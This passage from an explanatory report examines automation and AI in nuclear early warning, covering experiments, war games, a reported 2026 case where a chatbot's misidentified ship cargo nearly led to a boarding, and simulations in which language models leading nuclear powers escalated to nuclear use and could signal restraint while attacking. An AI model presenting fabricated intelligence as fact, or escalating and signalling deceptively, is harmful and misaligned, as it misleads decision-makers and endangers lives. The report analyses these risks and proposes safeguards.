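| Willingness to cross the red line | Lower; 20% were strongly opposed, against 10.9% | No clear difference | Lower; support fell by about 9 points |
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by accident | About 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

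The wording explains some of the disagreement. In the first experiment, participants read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments because humans might be able to override a real system. Their first result is therefore best read as the effect of an extreme form of automation, described in strong language.

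The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They thought an automated threat was hardly more likely to end in nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Backing down might also have been easier to justify to voters. The study does not test either explanation, and its sample of 117 MPs may have been too small to detect a modest difference in the other two rows.

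The result shows that a government could have a reason to remove people from a launch decision even if it thought they judged alarms better than computers do. Horowitz and colleagues had already argued that states might automate launch procedures, or threaten to, to gain an advantage over an adversary. They also expected automation to appeal most to countries that feared losing their ability to retaliate. Both motives would be strongest in a crisis. The Soviet proposal for fully automated retaliation included telling the adversary that the system was on, presumably to make the threat believable.

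Such a threat could also affect officers on the other side. If they knew that their adversary's computer could launch one weapon without a leader's decision, they would have less reason than Petrov did to dismiss an alarm that showed only a few missiles. This is an inference from the scenario, since no participant had to judge an alarm.

The experiments measured only how people in one threatened country reacted to a text about one imagined war. Participants faced no real consequences for their answers. They also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's orders. A real government would struggle to prove that it had given up control, and its enemies might suspect that someone could still switch the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this uncertainty could weaken the threat. They advise against adopting such systems and cite a survey of 85 experts, a large majority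 of whom thought that emerging technologies such as AI increased the risk of unintended nuclear escalation.

### War games and vulnerable command systems

War games put people closer to the decisions leaders face, because players have to choose an action and deal with an opponent. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023) ran a series of war-game experiments with military officers, government officials and academics from around the world. In a tense crisis, some groups could exploit a weakness in the computer systems that controlled their opponent's nuclear forces. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many of these groups used the exploit. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

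These players were choosing whether to strike, so the games are poor evidence about how officers judge a false alarm. They are more useful for judging NORAD's reported practice of treating unexplained sensor outages as hostile during a crisis. If experienced players often attack an opponent's command system when they can, an officer is right to be more suspicious of a sudden failure in a crisis than in calm times. Faulty equipment would still cause some of those failures, and the games cannot show how many.

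Between 79% and 89% of the groups in that scenario did not launch a nuclear attack, even with an apparent advantage over their opponent. This restraint is only partly reassuring, since one launch is enough to start a nuclear war. These figures alone do not show that the exploit caused the attacks, because some groups might have launched without it.

Players know that nobody will die, which may make them more willing to use nuclear weapons than a real leader would be. But they also do not fear for their families or their country, and that fear could drive a real leader to strike first. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so a percentage from a war game is a poor estimate of what governments would do. Comparing groups that face different conditions can still show which conditions make an attack more likely.

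## Artificial intelligence in nuclear warning, intelligence and advice

Warning systems have relied on computers since the Cold War, but those computers mostly followed rules that engineers wrote. Artificial intelligence (AI) now usually means software that learns patterns from data, including large language models, which generate text and run chatbots. Such software could help detect a launch, work out what an adversary intends, or advise a leader in a crisis. The United States clearly uses AI in intelligence work. There is much less public evidence that it uses AI to assess possible launches or that leaders turn to AI for advice.

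### What is in use in 2026

The semi-automated detection equipment that Agahi describes does not necessarily use AI, since American computers were already matching heat signatures in 1980. Agahi's description is therefore not evidence that software trained on data now judges whether a launch is an attack.

Officials describe AI in nuclear command as an aid to people. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions, which was a statement of intent. The clearest reported use is defensive. American agencies have paid for AI that tests whether hostile AI could break into military networks or crack nuclear codes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Such tests may make a forged order less likely, but they do not help anyone judge whether an alarm is real.

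The newspaper also calls AI critical to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned space-based missile shield, which many experts think fanciful. The shield's software would have to recognise an attack within minutes of launch and would be prone to the same false alarms as the warning system.

AI is already widespread in intelligence and planning. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. He had already introduced GenAI.mil, an AI platform for research and image analysis, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that in May eight companies agreed to deploy their most advanced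 AI on two classified networks, though the agreement does not show what officers later used the software for.

Commanders have also used AI to plan strikes. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that a system called Maven helped American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. One was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people. Outdated data was the likely cause, and Maven's role is still disputed.

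Most evidence about China concerns plans. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, covering command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The requests are good evidence of what Chinese officers wanted, but they do not show whether anyone delivered it.

A Chinese company, Jing'an, said it had used AI to cross-check ship and flight data and had followed more than 100 American warships, according to the Daily Herald. It also claimed to have tracked B-52 bombers near Venezuela. American officials are sceptical. But B-52s can carry nuclear weapons, so software that tracked them reliably would provide a kind of strategic warning, which KGB agents tried to produce by hand in Operation RYaN.

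### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the best-documented case of AI misleading a military about a nuclear matter, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

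The underlying intelligence concerned the ship's cargo list and came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about the list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the officials who received the report treated it as regular intelligence.

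Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Keating points out that it is also unclear how officials found the error. Later accounts differ on how the chatbot got its evidence. According to the Hindustan Times, it drew on signals intelligence held by the government, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst fed the material into it. If the analyst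 chose the documents, at least one person had probably seen the evidence. If the chatbot found them itself, perhaps nobody read the originals before the report went out.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* adds that US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately reply either. A defence official later told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. The official neither confirmed nor denied the story, but said the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

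Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have called for the inspectors general of the agencies involved to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. Many newspapers have retold the story, but they all rely on CNN's anonymous sources, so the repetition does not make it more certain.

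The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The aircraft were in the air, but for a war to start, the Americans would still have had to board the ship and China would have had to respond with force. There is no sign that either country raised the readiness of its nuclear forces, so this was not a nuclear crisis. But boarding a Chinese ship by mistake could have helped to start one.

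### How much was the machine's fault?

Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but nobody has reported why the analyst believed the chatbot. The analyst may have checked some of the answer or been in a hurry. Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who ran the war games on vulnerable command systems, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers failed to question where their data came from or tell their colleagues how uncertain it was. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

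The officers who received the report and sent up aircraft in 2026 apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, whereas Petrov knew in 1983 that a computer had raised the alarm and that the satellites had faults. Readers cannot allow for a machine's known weaknesses if the report looks like an experienced analyst's work.

One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since these tools became common. Such errors, often called hallucinations, are false statements that a language model presents as fact. No public count of them exists, and nobody knows how many mistakes analysts would have made without AI.

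### From a false belief to a believable alarm

The ship report was not strategic warning in the strict sense, because it did not claim that China was about to attack. A similar mistaken report about dispersed missiles or fuelled bombers would count as strategic warning. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, an alarm from one sensor was about 7,000 times as likely to be real in a crisis as in calm times. A false intelligence report that convinced officers they were in a crisis could therefore make the same alarm from the same sensor seem that much more likely to be real.

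Under the two-of-three rule that Blair described, such a report could also have taken the place of a radar. It is not publicly known whether any similar rule still exists.

Acting on a false report can also make it partly true. If American forces had boarded the ship, China might have sent warships or put some of its forces on alert. American analysts would then have had real signs of Chinese hostility and better reason to believe a later alarm. Finding the original error at that stage would not have removed the danger, because the tension would have been real.

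People made every decision in the ship case. An analyst chose to use the chatbot and to send the report, commanders prepared the operation, and officials stopped it, so a rule that only humans may order the use of force would have changed nothing. The officials showed that people can catch such an error, but they had the time it takes to reach and board a ship, whereas a president who has just heard of a missile launch would have minutes.

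### Language models as leaders in a crisis

A leader might also ask a chatbot what to do. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a letter in which two Democratic members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, request information from President Trump. They cite public reports that he spent hours talking to the chatbot Grok in December 2025 and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. The letter does not prove that the conversation took place. Asking about foreign opinion is also very different from asking whether to believe a missile warning.

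Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave when they play the leaders themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint and then attack. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

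At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a type meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply in those with a deadline.

The deadline effect matters most for warning systems, because a launch order also has a deadline. A model that seemed cautious in slow, open-ended tests might give much more aggressive advice in an emergency. But Payne's deadline was the end of a game, after which nothing counted, whereas a real leader would face the consequences. A model may escalate on the last turn because it has learned how games end.

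There are other reasons not to read the 95% as a forecast. With only 21 games, even if they were a random sample, the true rate for this game could be anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%, and a different scenario could produce a very different rate. The models had no information about the crisis beyond the text they were given, and they had no lives or cities to lose. They may have been reproducing patterns from the strategic writing and thrillers in their training data. Payne himself thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour.

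The human groups in Schneider's games launched nuclear attacks much less often than the models, between 11% and 21% of the time in one scenario. The comparison is weak because the rules and the weapons were different. To find out whether models are more aggressive than people, researchers would have to put both through the same simulated crisis.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a wargame and found broad agreement but also significant differences. That year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Those models are long obsolete, so the studies are mainly of historical interest, but Payne's results suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

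These simulations tested strategy, so they do not show how well a language model would judge a false alarm. A model that uses nuclear weapons too readily in a game might still be good at flagging a launch of five missiles from one base as an unlikely way to start a war.

### The case for AI in the warning system

AI could help most by saving time, for example by gathering satellite data, radar tracks and launch notices faster. If this halved the average time officers need to resolve a detection, the share of apparent submarine attacks still unresolved at the deadline would fall from 40% to about 16% in Barrett and colleagues' timing model.

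Such help seems well suited to some past alarms. Software that compared every display with the direct sensor data could have shown at once that the missiles of June 1980 appeared only on the displays. Software that searched incoming mail for launch notices might have connected Norway's 1995 letter with the rocket on the radar. Neither task requires a machine to decide whether war has begun, and ordinary programs could do much of the work of comparing displays with sensor data.

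AI might also filter out false alarms. The table extends the earlier Bayes' rule example by adding a filter that never blocks a real alarm. It shows how likely an alarm is to be real if it passes the filter.

| Share of false alarms the filter removes | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 29% |
| Half | 0.008% | 45% |
| Nine in ten | 0.04% | 81% |

A filter that removed nine in ten false alarms would spare officers most of the frightening incidents they now face. Officers would also find the remaining alarms much more believable in a crisis, and this would be justified if the filter worked as well as everyone thought.

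### Why nobody can be sure that it works

Engineers could measure the filter's performance in calm times, when there are plenty of harmless detections, but it is hard to know how well it would work in a crisis. Both sides might move forces, hold exercises and jam each other's sensors, and the filter might never have been trained on such conditions. If it removed only half of the false alarms in a crisis, an alarm would have a 45% chance of being real, while officers would believe the chance was 81%.

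It is even harder to test whether the filter would let every real attack through. To show with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than one attack in 100, engineers would need to test it on about 300 real attacks with no misses, but no such attack has ever happened. Test launches and space launches show how a rocket looks to a satellite or radar, so engineers can test that part well. But they can only guess how many missiles an enemy would fire, from where, and with what decoys.

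They would therefore have to train the filter partly on simulated attacks, and it would learn the designers' assumptions. Petrov had learned to expect a massive strike, and a filter trained on the same assumption would presumably have rejected his alarm correctly, but it might also have rejected a real attack by five missiles. Such a filter could also accept a false alarm. In November 1979 the false data came from a simulated attack, which a filter trained on simulations would recognise with the greatest confidence. Only checking the sensors, which had detected nothing, could have exposed the error.

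Even a filter that worked would leave officers with less experience of false alarms. If there were two serious false alarms a year, an officer who served for three years and was on duty a fifth of the time would have about a 70% chance of handling at least one. If a filter removed nine in ten of these alarms, the chance would fall to about 11%. Most officers would then face any serious alarm without ever having handled a false one, and with good reason to think that the machine is nearly always right. Drills could replace some of that experience, but officers usually know when they are in a drill.

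The time that AI saves may not go to careful judgement either. Intelligence agencies seem to have used at least some of it to produce more reports faster. Discussing the ship in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi, an expert on internet governance at Fudan University, similarly warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in embarrassing the United States, but the argument is sound. Planners in a nuclear command post who gained three minutes might give the president that time, or might start to count on a faster launch.

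The arguments for AI are therefore strongest for tasks where a person can quickly check the result, such as finding a launch notice or spotting a mismatch between two displays. The arguments for using it to judge whether an attack is under way are the weakest, because nobody has the data to test that judgment.

### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use, the first time the two countries had done so together. The commitment would at least embarrass a government that openly automated its launch decision, but it has no legal force and no means of verification. It also covers only the final decision, so AI can still shape the intelligence and warnings a leader relies on, and American and Chinese officials could have fully complied with it throughout the ship case.

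The UN General Assembly went further in 2025 with a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which include more than the decision to launch. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against this one, so it is unlikely to restrain either of them in a crisis. Other governments can still cite it when they ask nuclear powers to publish their policies.

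American policy has become less clear. A framework that accompanied Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 prohibited using AI to remove people from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, reports that Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum in June 2026. The new one, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), states that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says that systems in the field should still be controllable and preserve clear lines of accountability.

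In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Because this is a law, a president cannot rescind it as he can a memorandum. But it, too, mostly covers orders sent down the chain of command, with little on the intelligence that reaches those giving the orders.

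The June memorandum also called for revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested that the revision might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses while keeping a human in the loop for lethal ones. Even a strict directive would probably not have covered a false report about a ship's cargo, because such a report is not a weapon. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum leaves accountability with agency leaders and commanders, and urges Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into law. Accountability may make commanders more careful, but it cannot correct a mistake after missiles have been launched.

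Leaders would probably keep a promise to leave the final decision to humans in most crises, because they have little wish to give up that power. A leader might break the promise out of fear of dying in a first strike, or to make a threat more believable by automating it. Soviet planners considered full automation for similar reasons.

### Safeguards that might survive a crisis

Officers with independent access to the raw sensor data ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. AI makes this safeguard more important, because a summary can hide a mistake that the original data would reveal. Checking sensor data could work even under pressure, since a radar crew can report within seconds that its screen is empty. Reading intercepted messages takes much longer, and nobody will do it while a missile is in flight. Analysts would have to check the original intelligence when a report arrives, and certainly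 before anyone raises an alert level in response.

This check also fails if all the copies share a source. After the Minab strike, the software company Palantir changed Maven so that it rechecks its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. That helps if newer data is available, but rechecking the same outdated file would give the same wrong answer.

*Labels for AI-assisted intelligence.* If the ship report had noted that a chatbot identified the cargo, its readers would have had a reason to ask for the manifest. Such labels are easy to add and quick to read, but they would lose their value if nearly every report carried one, which may soon happen if three million people have these tools. A label stating whether a person had read the original evidence would be more useful. The Daily Beast reports that the US military has no single standard for checking AI-generated information,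 so it would have to set one before using such labels.

Warning software could show an estimated probability of attack instead of raising a plain alarm. But a figure such as 81% looks precise even if it comes from an untested filter and a guess about the adversary's intentions, and a president in a hurry might remember only that it was high. It would be safer to show what each sensor has reported separately from what intelligence had led officers to expect. Leaders could then see whether the evidence for an attack came from the sensors or from their own fears of the past week. This would reduce the risk of counting the same tension twice, and it requires no calculation during an emergency.

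The three senators wrote that no intelligence report should contain errors generated by AI, especially a report that could lead to action against a nuclear-armed country. No agency could meet that standard, just as none can guarantee reports free of human error. It would be more realistic to require at least two people to check the original evidence before any such action. Commanders would be tempted to waive this rule in a crisis, so it would need to apply automatically to certain steps, such as boarding a ship or raising an alert level.

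In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear systems for ways in which a mistake, a fault or a cyberattack could lead to a launch. Congress ordered one in 2021, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, has urged other nuclear powers to do the same. Reviewers work in calm times, so a crisis doesn't rush them, but their changes can still fail if officers abandon the new procedures when war seems close. A review that begins with the warning sensors would also miss errors like the one that sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship, because that error began when an analyst in an office unconnected to nuclear warning asked a chatbot a question.
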